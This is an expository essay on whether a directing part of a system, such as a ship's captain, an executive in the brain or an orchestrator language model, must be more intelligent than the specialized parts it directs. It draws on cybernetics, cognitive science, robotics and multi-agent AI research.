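# Must a central controller be more intelligent than the modules it directs?

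## The question and the terms it uses

A ship's captain directs a navigator, an engineer and a surgeon, each of whom is better at their own job than the captain would be. Many other systems also have one part that directs several specialized ones, including a firm with a manager over its specialists, an AI system in which one language model assigns work to several others and, on some accounts, the human mind.

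People often confuse two questions about such a system. The first is whether it needs anyone in the captain's place, or whether the officers could run the ship among themselves. The second is whether a captain, if there is one, must be more intelligent than the officers. Answering one question doesn't answer the other. A crew might need a captain only because two people can't steer at once and somebody has to break ties, which a fairly dull captain could do. Another crew might sail well without a captain but, if the owners insist on appointing one, sail better under a clever captain than a dull one.

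The idea that directing is its own kind of work goes back at least to Plato. In *Statesman* (1925 in Harold North Fowler's translation), the leading speaker separates the statesman from the general, the judge and the orator. The orator knows how to persuade a crowd and the general knows how to wage a war, but the statesman decides whether to use persuasion or force, and whether to go to war. On this view, the statesman directs the people who practice these arts and chooses the moment for great measures, so he doesn't have to be a better general than the general. He still needs knowledge of his own. Plato compares him to a captain who looks after ship and sailors from moment to moment, relying on knowledge rather than written rules. The distinction between directing and doing leaves open how much intelligence directing takes.

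### Controllers and modules

A controller, or executive, is the part of a system that directs other parts and takes no direction from them. A module is a part that does one kind of work and that a controller can direct as a unit. It may be a process in a brain, a member of a crew or a whole language model. Evolutionary psychologists use "module" more narrowly. *Is General Intelligence Compatible with Evolutionary Psychology?* (Kaufman, 2011) describes their modules as dedicated information-processing mechanisms that operate on specific content. A ship's surgeon, who can think about more than medicine, is hardly a module in that sense, but counts as one here because the captain can send the surgeon to the sick bay as a unit.

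Whether something is a controller or a module depends on the system being considered. A ship's engineer is a module of the ship but the controller of the engine room, and the captain takes orders from a shipping company. Taking direction also differs from taking information. A navigator who reports a reef dead ahead leaves the captain very little choice, but the captain still gives the order. If the captain can never question the navigator's reports, the captain has formal authority, which is the right to decide, but the navigator may hold real authority, which is effective control over what is decided.

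A system has a distinguished controller when one particular part holds the directing role throughout. Some AI systems have no such controller. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a "swarm" design for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks using tools. One agent works until it determines that another is better suited to continue, then passes on control and the shared context. Some agent is always in charge, but none holds the directing role permanently. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) make the same distinction between hierarchical delegation, in which an orchestrator (a language model that controls other models) gives a task to a sub-agent, and delegation among peers.

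### Four things "more intelligent" can mean

The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby (2015) argues in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* that "a program that makes you intelligent about one thing makes you stupid about others". A brain is tiny compared with the world it has to cope with, so evolution kept shortcuts that fit one domain well and ignore nearly everything outside it. Minds grow more intelligent by combining many of these specialists, which Tooby calls idiot savants. This reduces the range of things they are stupid about but never eliminates it. Tooby calls it a delusion that intelligence is a single stuff that beings have more or less of. Most people have this intuition about a parent and a child, assuming that the more intelligent of the two knows everything the other knows and more. If that were right, a captain more intelligent than the surgeon could also do the surgeon's job.

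Tooby also concluded in 2015 that there could be no master algorithm for general intelligence, and that adding transistors would not produce one. That conclusion looks much weaker now. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues scored GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025, on ten abilities worth ten points each. Newer language models have since overtaken both, but the total rose from 27 for GPT-4 to 57 for GPT-5. Seven of the ten scores rose and none fell, which is hard to reconcile with a law that getting better at one thing makes a mind worse at the rest. GPT-5's profile was still very uneven, with full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories. So a more modest version of Tooby's point survives, and it is the version that matters for central controllers. The more able of two minds need not know everything the less able one knows.

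"More intelligent" can then mean at least four things.

Intelligence can mean general ability, or how well a part does across many kinds of task. Psychologists in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll tradition, the source of the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues scored, put a general factor at the top of a hierarchy, broad abilities below it and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a total score can hide a serious weakness. A system could score 90% overall and still suffer from a kind of amnesia if the missing points were the ones for long-term memory storage. In this report, "more intelligent" without qualification means higher in general ability. The capability gap is the difference in general ability between controller and module, and it can favour either one.

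Intelligence can mean domain knowledge, or what a part knows about one kind of task. In this sense the surgeon is ahead of the captain on surgery, even if the captain is better at reasoning in general. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists sixteen broad human abilities from the same tradition, and it lists domain-specific knowledge separately from fluid reasoning.

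"More intelligent" can mean having more information about the present situation. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) contrasts scientific knowledge with knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, a shipper who makes a living from the empty or half-filled journeys of tramp steamers needs to know which hold has room this week. People have this kind of knowledge mostly because of where they are. An engineer hears a bearing grind because the engineer is next to it, though it takes domain knowledge to tell what the noise means. Hayek argues that statistics can't carry such knowledge to a central planner, because they lump together things that differ in ways that may matter to the decision. He therefore wants the "man on the spot" to decide, but adds that this person can't decide from local facts alone. The engineer may know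 that the engine should stop without knowing, as the captain does, that the wind is pushing the ship towards rocks.

Intelligence can also mean speed or capacity, which is how much a part can hold or attend to at once. On the speed tests of Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 and GPT-4 both scored three points out of ten, although GPT-5's total score was double GPT-4's. Capacity limits how many others a controller can direct. In the study of organisations, the span of control is the number of workers a single manager can effectively manage. Tomašev and colleagues ask how many AI agents a human expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors.

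The four overlap. Hendrycks and colleagues include general knowledge, working memory and speed in their measure of general ability, and nobody does well across many tasks without some of each. It still helps to distinguish them, because a controller can be ahead of its modules on one and behind on another at the same time. Suppose a fire breaks out in a ship's engine room. The engineer may well be more intelligent in general, and she certainly knows more about fuel lines and can see what is burning. The captain knows that a tanker lies close to port and that one stoker has not answered the roll call, and has had twenty years' practice at following several reports at once. Whether to flood the engine room with carbon dioxide depends on the fire and on where the stoker is, so knowing which of them is more intelligent would not help much with the decision.

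Designers of AI systems can hold one sense of "more intelligent" fixed and vary another, which a shipping company can't easily do. In *ODSA* (2026), the orchestrator and the worker models that carry out its tasks are all calls to the same language model, so there is no capability gap between them. The orchestrator's only advantage is information, because it keeps the whole conversation about the problem while each worker sees only the problem and its own instruction. The manager model in *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (2026) is in nearly the opposite position. It plans software work without seeing the code, using text reports from a worker model that has access to all of it.

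### Five jobs a controller may have

"Intelligent enough" also depends on the work, and directing a ship is several kinds of work:

- choosing which module acts, as when the captain decides who takes the wheel in a storm (a controller with only this job is a selector);
- dividing the work into parts and telling each module what to do;
- judging what comes back, for instance whether a repair is good enough to sail on;
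- setting goals, such as which port to make for and what to give up to reach it;
- handling exceptions, the problems that nobody planned for or that a module has tried and failed to solve.

Not every controller has all five. *ODSA*'s orchestrator never attempts the problem itself, and decides only what to do next and when to stop. The orchestrator in *E³-Orch* (2026) does more. Given a user's query, it proposes an intermediate milestone, splits the milestone into subtasks, notes which subtasks depend on which, and picks a model for each from a list of profiles that cover capabilities, cost and tools. It then combines the results and decides whether to start another round or finish. So it chooses, divides, judges and sets the intermediate goals, but the final goal comes from the user. Tomašev and colleagues find existing AI systems weakest at handling exceptions, since their methods rely on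 simple heuristics and cope badly with unexpected failures.

The intelligence required may well differ from job to job. To choose well, a captain has to know who is good at what, which doesn't require having any of the skills. On judging work, Aristotle's *Politics*, in a passage reprinted by the website Classical Wisdom, argues that the pilot judges a rudder better than the carpenter who made it, and the guest judges a feast better than the cook. This argument works where use reveals quality, but less well for an operation, where the patient may find out too late. Tomašev and colleagues make a related distinction by how verifiable a task is. A program can check a formal proof, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote it, but open-ended research calls for either a highly trusted worker or expensive oversight. A shipowner who has never been to sea can still set the goal by naming the port. Handling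 exceptions looks hardest for a captain of modest ability, since some exceptions are problems the specialists couldn't solve, but the captain may be able to radio someone ashore. Escalation means passing a problem to another level because the present one can't solve it.

Some direct evidence suggests that directing work and doing it draw on different abilities. *PerspectiveGap* (2026) reports a test of 33 commercial language models on 110 scenarios. Each model had to write separate instructions for the agents in a team, giving each agent only the information its role needed. The models gave agents irrelevant material, left out context that the agents had to share, and sometimes put instructions where the agent concerned could not see them. Even models that are strong at coding, such as Opus 4.8, made these mistakes. This is good evidence that being good at the work does not make a model good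 at assigning it. The test doesn't settle whether a model that is weaker overall could learn to assign work well.

### How little could the controller be?

An informal proposal from the days when GPT-3 was the most prominent language model describes a "dumb AI kernel", a core program with hardly any abilities that directs narrow, unintelligent tools. For example, the kernel looks something up in a database, feeds the result to a route-finding tool, and passes the route to a tool that controls an output device. Any intelligence the whole system has would come from the way the pieces fit together. The next step would be to remove the tools one at a time until nothing more can go without breaking the system. The proposal includes no experiments and leaves several questions open: how small the remainder would be, whether it could be little more than a loop that runs forever, whether the kernel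 itself must remember and learn or tools could do that as well, and whether people would find a system more intelligent than any human easier to control if its kernel were less intelligent.

The difficulty is that something has to determine that the database's result should go to the route-finder. If the kernel makes that choice, it needs whatever intelligence the choice takes. If a programmer fixed the order in advance, the kernel needs no intelligence, because the programmer has already used their own to make the choice.

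Tooby's bundle of idiot savants has the same difficulty. It needs some way to identify the problems on which switching on a given specialist leaves you better off. It also needs common formats, so that one specialist can use another's results, and rules for which program overrides which when they conflict, as when Tooby was halfway up a cliff in the Sierra, caught between terror of falling and the need to reach somewhere safe. Tooby credits natural selection with the solution, since it repeatedly tested whole bundles by how well they regulated behaviour. So perhaps a very simple controller can be enough where a long process has already fitted the system to the situations it will meet, though a new situation would be a harder test.

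The question matters to AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend, for two reasons. First, people may come to direct systems more capable than themselves, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun publicly disagree about whether that can work. Second, developers now build AI systems out of several models and have to decide which one directs the others. They have not settled on whether it should be more or less capable than the models it directs. *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* reports that a manager-worker arrangement hurts performance when the two models are equally capable, and cites other work in which weak orchestrators directing strong subagents beat uniform systems by 31% on certain benchmarks. In *ODSA*'s design, the controller and the modules it directs are equally capable.

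## What theory requires of a central controller

Two theoretical arguments about how intelligent a controller must be seem at first to conflict. Since the 1940s, philosophers and psychologists have warned against explaining an intelligent system by an intelligent controller inside it, because the controller then needs explaining too. This argument favours a simple controller. In the 1950s the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), showed that a regulator with too few responses can't keep a system stable under varied disturbances, which seems to favour a more complex controller.

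### The homunculus regress

We cannot explain seeing by saying that something in the brain looks at the image light forms on the retina, because that something would also have to see. If it sees by means of a smaller viewer inside it, then the smaller viewer's sight needs explaining too, and so on without end. Philosophers call the inner viewer a homunculus, Latin for "little man". The same regress threatens any theory that people plan well because some part of them plans well.

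In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle used a regress argument against the view that acting intelligently means first considering a rule and then applying it. Considering rules is itself something people do well or badly. A chess player, for example, can recall a sound maxim that is irrelevant to her position. If every intelligent act needed an earlier intelligent act to direct it, she would have to consider how best to consider her move before considering it, and so on without end, so she could never move. Some intelligent acts must therefore happen without a prior act directing them.

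The psychologist Fred Attneave argued in *In Defense of Homunculi* (1961) that the regress arises only if the homunculus, or little man, does everything. Once a theory gives some of the work to other parts, the homunculus has less to do than the whole person. The theory has then divided the problem, perhaps crudely but not absurdly.

In *Brainstorms* (1978), Daniel Dennett showed how an AI programmer can avoid an endless regress of intelligent parts. The programmer can start with a diagram whose boxes each do something that takes intelligence, such as proposing or comparing chess moves, but have a narrower job than the whole program. The programmer then breaks each box into simpler ones, and repeats this until the boxes at the bottom only have to answer yes or no, which a switch can do. The regress ends because the parts at each level are less intelligent than those one level up.

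Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986) explains the mind as a collection of simple agents, some of which direct others. When a child stacks blocks, an agent called Builder activates other agents to start the tower, add to it and stop. The agent that adds blocks activates others to find a block, pick it up and put it down. Builder itself only turns other agents on and off, but the system made up of Builder and all the agents beneath it knows how to make towers. People who ask how intelligent a controller is can easily confuse these two descriptions. Saying that a chief executive "built a railway" is a description of the second kind, because it credits the executive with the work of the whole company.

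A programmer, evolution or learning still has to arrange the unintelligent parts correctly, as with Tooby's idiot savants. Builder works because its helpers run in the right order, and a set of switches wired at random does nothing useful.

### Baddeley's placeholder and the gate that replaced it

The study of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, contains a well-documented example of a homunculus, an inner agent whose own intelligence is left unexplained. In 1974 Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed two short-term stores, one for speech sounds and one for visual and spatial information, both directed by a "central executive". Researchers learned a good deal about the stores, and they attributed to the executive whatever functions the stores could not explain.

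In a 2012 review, *Working Memory: Theories, Models, and Controversies*, Baddeley admitted that the central executive had long been a homunculus. He agreed with Attneave that a homunculus is useful as long as psychologists treat it as a marker for what they have yet to explain. He thought they should list its jobs, such as focusing attention or switching between tasks, and explain them one at a time until it has nothing left to do.

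In *Making Working Memory Work* (2003), the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly complained of an executive whose "magical and unexplained powers make the frontal cortex smart". In *Banishing the Homunculus* (2006), Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly reviewed a long effort to replace that executive with a mechanism that can run on a computer.

A task from this line of research shows what the mechanism has to do. Digits and letters appear one after another on a screen. If the most recent digit was a 1, the person should respond when an A is followed by an X. If it was a 2, they should respond when a B is followed by a Y. So the person must remember the digit for a long time as letters pass, and remember each letter just long enough to check the next one. The task seems to require a controller that understands the instructions.

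In the model, groups of cells in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, hold items by continually exciting one another. A gate stays shut by default, which protects the stored items from distraction. The basal ganglia, deeper structures that also help to select movements, open the gate when a new item should replace an old one. Later versions of the model, such as the one in *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity*, have several groups of cells with separate gates, so the letter can change while the digit stays the same. They also have output gates that determine which stored items affect what happens next.

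*Analogous computations in working memory input, output and motor gating* describes how the gates learn when to open without being told. Bursts of the chemical dopamine strengthen the gating actions that led to success. If storing a digit tends to be followed by a correct answer, the network becomes more likely to store digits. Each gate can only open or stay shut, but after enough trials the network behaves as if something inside it understood the instructions.

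*Cognitive Control*, an essay on these models, reports that they can also apply a gating policy from one setting to new tasks. It acknowledges that most models of cognitive control explain simple laboratory tasks but do not scale up to the complexity of everyday life. The evidence from people is suggestive at best. In *Cognitive Control of Working Memory* (2021), a mathematical analysis of people's performance on memory tasks gave results consistent with a gate of this kind, but its measures of the gate's opening and closing may also have picked up the general difficulty of switching between tasks.

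Even if the model is entirely right, the brain still has a controller, because the gates direct what memory holds. Hazy and colleagues removed the need for that controller to be intelligent before training. Training, and whoever decided which answers to reward, did the work that an intelligent controller would otherwise have had to do. A programmer who fixes the order of the tools in advance does that work for the "dumb AI kernel".

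The regress argument is good evidence that pointing to an intelligent controller explains little about intelligence, but it is no evidence that such controllers don't exist. Some ship captains are more intelligent than anyone else on board. Calling such a captain intelligent doesn't explain her intelligence, but she still gives the orders, and her own brain consists of parts that are much less intelligent than she is.

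Dennett's condition compares a whole with its own parts, level by level. It doesn't compare parts at the same level, such as a captain and an engineer, so it allows the captain to be more or less intelligent than the engineer. Using a very capable language model as the orchestrator of an AI system doesn't create a regress either, because the designer wants work done and can leave the question of what makes the orchestrator capable to whoever studies that model.

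### Requisite variety

Ashby set out the second argument in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) as a game between a source of disturbances, D, and a regulator, R. D picks a row of a table. R sees the row and picks a column. The letter where the row and column cross is the outcome.

| D's move | R plays α | R plays β | R plays γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

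With this table, R can make the outcome *a* every time by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. Without γ, R has no reply to row 3 that gives *a*, so a long run of play will produce at least two different outcomes, whatever R does.

Ashby's law of requisite variety generalises this. "Variety" is the number of distinguishable possibilities. If no outcome appears twice in the same column, then

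number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses.

The proof takes a few lines. Since an outcome occurs at most once in each column, R can reach it from at most as many rows as there are columns. With two columns, any one outcome can cover at most two rows, so eight rows need at least four outcomes. Measured in bits (logarithms to base 2, so that eight possibilities make three bits), the division becomes a subtraction:

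V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses).

Suppose a ship can face eight kinds of trouble and its captain has two responses, holding course or making for port. If the officers do nothing on their own, and no two troubles end the same way under the same order, there are at least 8 ÷ 2 = 4 possible outcomes, or 3 − 1 = 2 bits. To guarantee a single outcome, safe arrival, the captain alone would need at least eight responses.

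A captain with competent officers can do with fewer. Say that the engineer, the surgeon and the rest deal with most of the trouble themselves, and that what remains for the captain comes in just two kinds, "we can handle this at sea" and "we need a port". The captain's share of the problem now has two disturbances and two responses, and 2 ÷ 2 = 1. Two responses suffice, provided that the right order really does bring the ship home in each case. (The law gives only a minimum. A badly arranged table can make the result much worse.)

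The law still applies to the ship as a whole. If each of the two reports covers four kinds of trouble, the officers must treat those four differently, and their two bits of variety plus the captain's one bit make up the three bits that the eight troubles require. If the officers only sorted the troubles into two kinds and passed them on, the reports would show two kinds of trouble while the ship still faced eight, and the voyage could still end in at least four different ways.

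Ashby's version in terms of entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, adds something about information. Assume that with the response held fixed, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. Then, writing H for entropy,

H(outcome) ≥ H(disturbance) − [H(response) − H(response, given the disturbance)].

The bracketed expression is the information that the responses carry about the disturbances. Responses that vary at random add nothing to it. If a captain receives only two kinds of report, orders based on those reports alone can carry at most one bit about what has gone wrong, even if there are forty possible orders. More intelligence wouldn't remove that limit, though an intelligent captain might think of going below to get more information.

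The condition that no outcome repeats within a column matters a good deal. In one of Ashby's exercises, a butler doesn't know which of three guests is coming to dinner. Mr A drinks sherry or wine, Mrs B gin or brandy, and Mr C red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. Two drinks are enough for the three guests because sherry suits both men, so the same good outcome appears twice in the sherry column. If outcomes can repeat up to *k* times in a column, the minimum number of distinct outcomes falls to the number of disturbances divided by *k* times the number of responses. Another of Ashby's examples is a tortoise's shell, which makes many kinds of bites and blows nearly harmless without choosing a response.

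Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* uses this allowance, which it calls buffering, to argue against a popular version of the law, in which a controller needs at least as much variety as whatever disturbs it. A bacterium looking for food and avoiding poison copes with a fairly complex environment using only two actions, raising or lowering the rate of its random movements. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, goes further, calling the law a limited tautology and warning that designers who treat it as an empirical truth may miss options. Ashby would have partly agreed, since he insisted that the law concerns arrangements in a table and doesn't depend on experiment. The law is best used as a check on proposed arrangements, because it can show that one won't work but not how to run a system.

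A controller can have this variety without being intelligent. A telephone switchboard with a thousand settings has far more possible responses than most captains have orders to give. Choosing the right setting is the difficult part, and Ashby's law doesn't measure that difficulty because both players in his game can see the whole table of outcomes. A real controller usually has to learn what its responses will do, and some tables are much harder to learn than others.

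### Must a good regulator contain a model?

In 1970 Ashby and Roger Conant published *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. If the title were true in the ordinary sense of "model", a controller would have to be at least as intelligent as the modules it directs. To direct a brilliant engineer, the captain would need a working copy of the engineer.

The proof shows something much weaker. Conant and Ashby count a regulator as good if it minimises the entropy of the outcome, which means making the outcome as predictable as possible. If a regulator sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another in the same state of the system, it could make outcomes more predictable by always producing whichever of the two is more common overall. So the best regulator produces a single outcome for each state. Several responses may lead to that outcome, but alternating between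 them is needlessly complex, so the simplest of the best regulators gives one fixed response in each state. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system.

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth (2021) suspects that the theorem's original paper has the most misleading title and summary of any mathematics paper he has read. The proof assumes that the regulator already knows the system's state perfectly, so it has nothing to work out. A regulator that simply copies the state as its output would count as a model, and so would a captain who orders "full ahead" in every state of the sea, because the order never varies for a given state. Low entropy also makes an outcome predictable but not necessarily good, since a captain who wrecks the ship on the same reef every voyage has reduced the entropy to zero. *Thoughts on the good regulator theorem* similarly concludes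 that the main theorem is correct but trivial.

Wentworth's repair replaces predictability with expected utility, or how good the outcome is on average, and lets the regulator be uncertain about the state. More importantly, it has information arrive in two rounds. The regulator first sees some data about the system and stores a summary of it. Later it receives a second message, which determines what problem it has to solve, and it must act on only the summary and that message.

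Suppose a captain hears the officers' reports in the evening, has a small notebook, and may receive any of many possible orders from the company at midnight. If two sets of reports justify the same beliefs about the ship, the captain can write the same note for both. If they justify different beliefs, and at least one possible order would call for different actions under those beliefs, the notes must differ or the captain will sometimes act wrongly. The shortest notebook that always suffices therefore encodes exactly the probabilities that the reports justify, and can fairly be called a model.

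This conclusion requires four conditions. The decisions must be optimal, the information must arrive in at least two stages, storing it must take enough resources to rule out keeping everything, and the later messages must be varied enough that every difference in belief matters for some decision. A ship's captain differs from many simpler controllers in the variety of these later messages. If the company only ever asks a ferry captain whether to sail at six, the captain can keep a single yes or no in the notebook.

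Simple controllers also explain why some people never accepted the slogan that every good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates. Researchers in artificial life, who build lifelike behaviour in software and robots, have produced many agents that do their tasks with no apparent model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, show that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having a model. The result supports part of the original intuition, but it doesn't imply that a regulator needs any minimum internal complexity.

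A stronger result comes from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025), which examines what follows if an agent is competent at a wide range of goals, however it is built. The environments have finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another stays fixed over time. A goal is a series of up to *n* subgoals to reach in order, or a choice between such series. The agent's failure rate δ is the largest fraction by which its chance of success may fall below that of the best possible agent, so with δ = 0.1 it succeeds at least 90% as often.

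They then recover the agent's knowledge by offering it choices. Put in terms of the ship, suppose a certain repair holds with probability P, and offer a competent captain two goals. One is to see at most *r* of the next 50 repairs hold, and the other is to see more than *r* hold. When *r* is small the captain goes for "more than *r*". As *r* rises there comes a point where the captain switches to "at most *r*". A perfect captain switches at the median number of successes, so if the switch comes at about 40, P is about 0.8. By asking enough such questions, Richens and colleagues can reconstruct the probabilities of everything the agent's actions may lead to, with an error of at most

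√( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for goals up to 50 steps deep and at most about 0.05 for goals up to 200 steps deep. An agent that can reliably carry out long plans must therefore encode an accurate predictive model of its environment in its behaviour, even if its designers did not intend it to.

Rare events are an exception. If P = 0.01, the error bound at 50 steps is about 0.02, twice the probability. An agent can therefore be very good at achieving its goals with almost no information about how often an uncommon failure happens. This is a little worrying for any controller that has to handle exceptions.

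Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing about the probabilities of outcomes can be recovered from an agent that is optimal only at immediate goals. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work, not whether that likelihood is 90% or 9%. If the modules are treated as the controller's environment, a controller that assigns one task at a time without planning further ahead seems to be in this position. It has to rank the modules on each kind of task, while a controller that plans many tasks ahead has to know roughly how often each module will fail.

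Experiments by Richens and colleagues suggest that the result doesn't depend on strict competence. They trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee no longer applied. The probabilities the researchers recovered still had low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The researchers note that the theorem proves the information is in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees everything, which no captain does. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment.

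### How coarse the model can be

Even a controller with long plans may not need a detailed model of its modules. In the theorem of Richens and colleagues, the environment is whatever set of states the goals refer to. If the captain's goals concern only whether the engine is running, the theorem doesn't require the captain to know anything about valves. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) makes the same point about models in general, which need to capture only the properties relevant to their purpose. Ashby recommended this in 1956. An engineer who took account of every atom would never build a bridge, so engineers treat girders as units, which happens to work for girders.

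In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the parts inside each subsystem affect one another strongly and the subsystems affect one another only weakly. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between rooms insulate well but imperfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the temperatures start out uneven, they even out within each room in hours, while differences between rooms last for days.

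As a result, each room behaves over a few hours almost as if the others weren't there. Over several days, a room does respond to the others, but only to their average temperatures, because by then the rooms differ in nothing else. With eight rooms of eight cubicles each, somebody predicting next week's temperatures can start from the 8 room averages instead of all 64 cubicle temperatures. How much this simplifies the prediction depends on how weak the links between rooms are. If the effects between rooms are a hundredth as strong as the effects within them, changes between rooms take roughly a hundred times as long, which gives each room plenty of time to settle in between.

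Thousands of things happen among the pumps and bearings in a ship's engine room every minute, but most of them affect only each other. Over a day, the rest of the ship is affected by the speed available, the fuel used and the likelihood of a breakdown. A captain who knows those three things can plan the voyage without knowing how the engineer achieves them, so the engineer can be much more intelligent than the captain without causing any difficulty. The orchestrator in *E³-Orch* chooses from model profiles that are about as coarse as the captain's information.

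But someone has to pick the right things to report. Ashby showed that a four-state machine with its states in a fixed order can be simplified in several ways, and that merging two states loses a distinction that no later merging can restore. Simplification can also change what appears to happen. In one of his examples, a five-state machine always ends up in a cycle, but merging its states in a certain way produces a two-state machine that comes to rest. Both descriptions are true, but of different systems. Similarly, a captain who hears only that the engine is "running" may not learn that it is shaking itself to pieces.

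Near-decomposability is also a property of the ship, not the captain, and it can disappear suddenly. On an ordinary day the engineer, the navigator and the surgeon hardly affect one another, and the captain needs only a sentence from each. If the generator fails in a storm, the pumps, the steering and the lights in the sick bay all depend on the same few batteries, and what the surgeon needs in the next ten minutes limits what the engineer can do. Three separate summaries no longer tell the captain enough. While this lasts, the captain needs a more detailed model of how the officers' work fits together, or an engineer who already has one.

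## Systems that work without a central controller

Engineers and natural selection have both produced systems in which no part directs all the others. Most of these systems still have a central element, such as a fixed ranking or a threshold, but it is usually much simpler than the parts around it.

### Robots built in layers

In the early 1980s a typical mobile robot used its sensors to build a model of the room, planned a route through the model, and then moved. Rodney Brooks of MIT dropped the model and the planner in *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1986). In his subsumption architecture, each layer connects sensors to motors and produces a complete behaviour. The lowest layer keeps the robot from hitting things. Once that worked, Brooks added a layer that made the robot wander, and then one that made it pick out distant places and head for them.

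A higher layer influences a lower one by suppression, which means briefly replacing a signal on one of the lower layer's wires with its own. The lower layer keeps running as before and has no information about where the signal came from. If a higher layer breaks, the robot still avoids obstacles.

Brooks's student Jonathan Connell built Herbert, a robot that wandered around MIT offices collecting empty drinks cans. Its wheels brought the arm into line with a can and stopped, but the wheels' program sent no signal to the arm's. The arm began to reach when its own program detected that the wheels had stopped turning. Genghis, a six-legged robot from the same laboratory, walked over rough ground using 57 small state machines, none of which controlled the walk as a whole.

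In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Brooks wondered how many layers he could add before their interactions became too complex. The limit seems to have been low. In *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998), the roboticist Erann Gat argued that the layered approach had stalled after the robot Herbert. Higher layers interfered with the internal workings of lower ones, so nobody could design or change a layer on its own. Many roboticists went back to using a planner, but put it on top of a layer of quick reactions.

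Brooks's robots still have one centralized element, a set of fixed priorities. Brooks decided in advance which signal would override the others at each junction. Fixed priorities work well enough for avoiding walls, but nobody could have sent Herbert, one of these robots, to fetch a particular book without rewiring the robot.

### A blackboard and a market

Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding system that Lee Erman, Frederick Hayes-Roth and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon described in 1980, let its parts cooperate more flexibly. Its specialist programs communicated only through a shared memory called a blackboard. One program proposed syllables that would fit the sounds, another proposed words that would fit the syllables, and another predicted which words could come next. Each program responded to the kinds of entries it could use and added its own guesses, with ratings, so a clearly spoken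 word in the middle of a sentence could prompt guesses about the words on both sides. Hearsay-II understood roughly 90% of its test sentences, with a vocabulary of about a thousand words.

Usually several programs had something to add at once, and the computer could run only one. A scheduler therefore rated each waiting action by how promising it looked and ran the best. The scheduler needed no knowledge of phonetics, but it did need good ratings, which were also hard to produce. In 1985 Barbara Hayes-Roth gave the scheduling problem its own blackboard, where further specialist programs proposed strategies. A simple loop still had to pick which specialist ran next, so the regress ended much as Dennett said it should, in something too simple to need explaining. Despite its flexibility, the speech system was less accurate than Harpy, a rival from the same university that compiled its knowledge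 of speech into one large network.

In Reid Smith's contract net (1980), machines bid for tasks instead of having a permanent scheduler assign them. A computer needing help broadcasts an announcement that describes the task, lists which machines are eligible, specifies what a bid should contain and sets a deadline. Other machines compare the announcements they receive and bid on the tasks that suit them. The announcer awards the contract to the best bidder, which may split the task and announce the pieces in turn. A machine can manage one task while working as a contractor on another.

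No machine controls the whole network, but each task has a controller while it lasts. That controller can work with very little information about the other machines because each bidder supplies the local facts, much as Hayek's shipper reports which hold has room that week. The bids are the weak point, because a machine that overestimates its abilities will keep winning work it can't do, and the controller will find out only afterwards, if at all.

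### Bees and octopuses

*Honeybee Democracy* (Seeley, 2010) describes how a honeybee swarm chooses a home without a manager. Around ten thousand bees hang from a branch with their queen, who plays no part in the choice, while a few hundred scouts search for a hollow tree. A scout that finds one returns and dances to indicate its direction and distance, repeating the dance more times for a better cavity. Other scouts follow the directions, inspect the cavity and dance according to their own assessment. Each scout dances less after every trip, so support for a mediocre site fades unless new scouts keep joining, and hardly any scout has to compare two sites.

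Scouts settle the choice at the cavities. Once about 20 or 30 of them are at the same cavity together, they go back and make a piping sound that prompts the other bees to warm up for flight. Seeley and Kirk Visscher tested this by putting five good nest boxes side by side, which spread the scouts out. The dancing went on as usual, but the swarms took off later, as expected if the trigger is a quorum at one site rather than agreement among the dancers. On an island with almost no natural nest sites, Seeley and Susannah Buhrman offered five swarms one good box and four mediocre ones, and four of the swarms chose the good box.

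In a bee swarm, the central element is a threshold that every scout carries. Natural selection set its level, and a lower threshold would make swarms faster but more prone to mistakes. The method also depends on having a problem that suits it. All the options are of one kind, every scout can judge one for herself, and bees have faced the same choice for millions of years.

People often cite the octopus as an example of a body without central control, since well over half of its roughly 500 million nerve cells are in its arms. Germán Sumbre and colleagues (2001) cut the connection between an arm and the brain, then stimulated the arm electrically or by touch. A bend formed and travelled towards the tip, much as it does when an intact octopus reaches for something. The arm's own nerves can evidently control the details of reaching without the brain.

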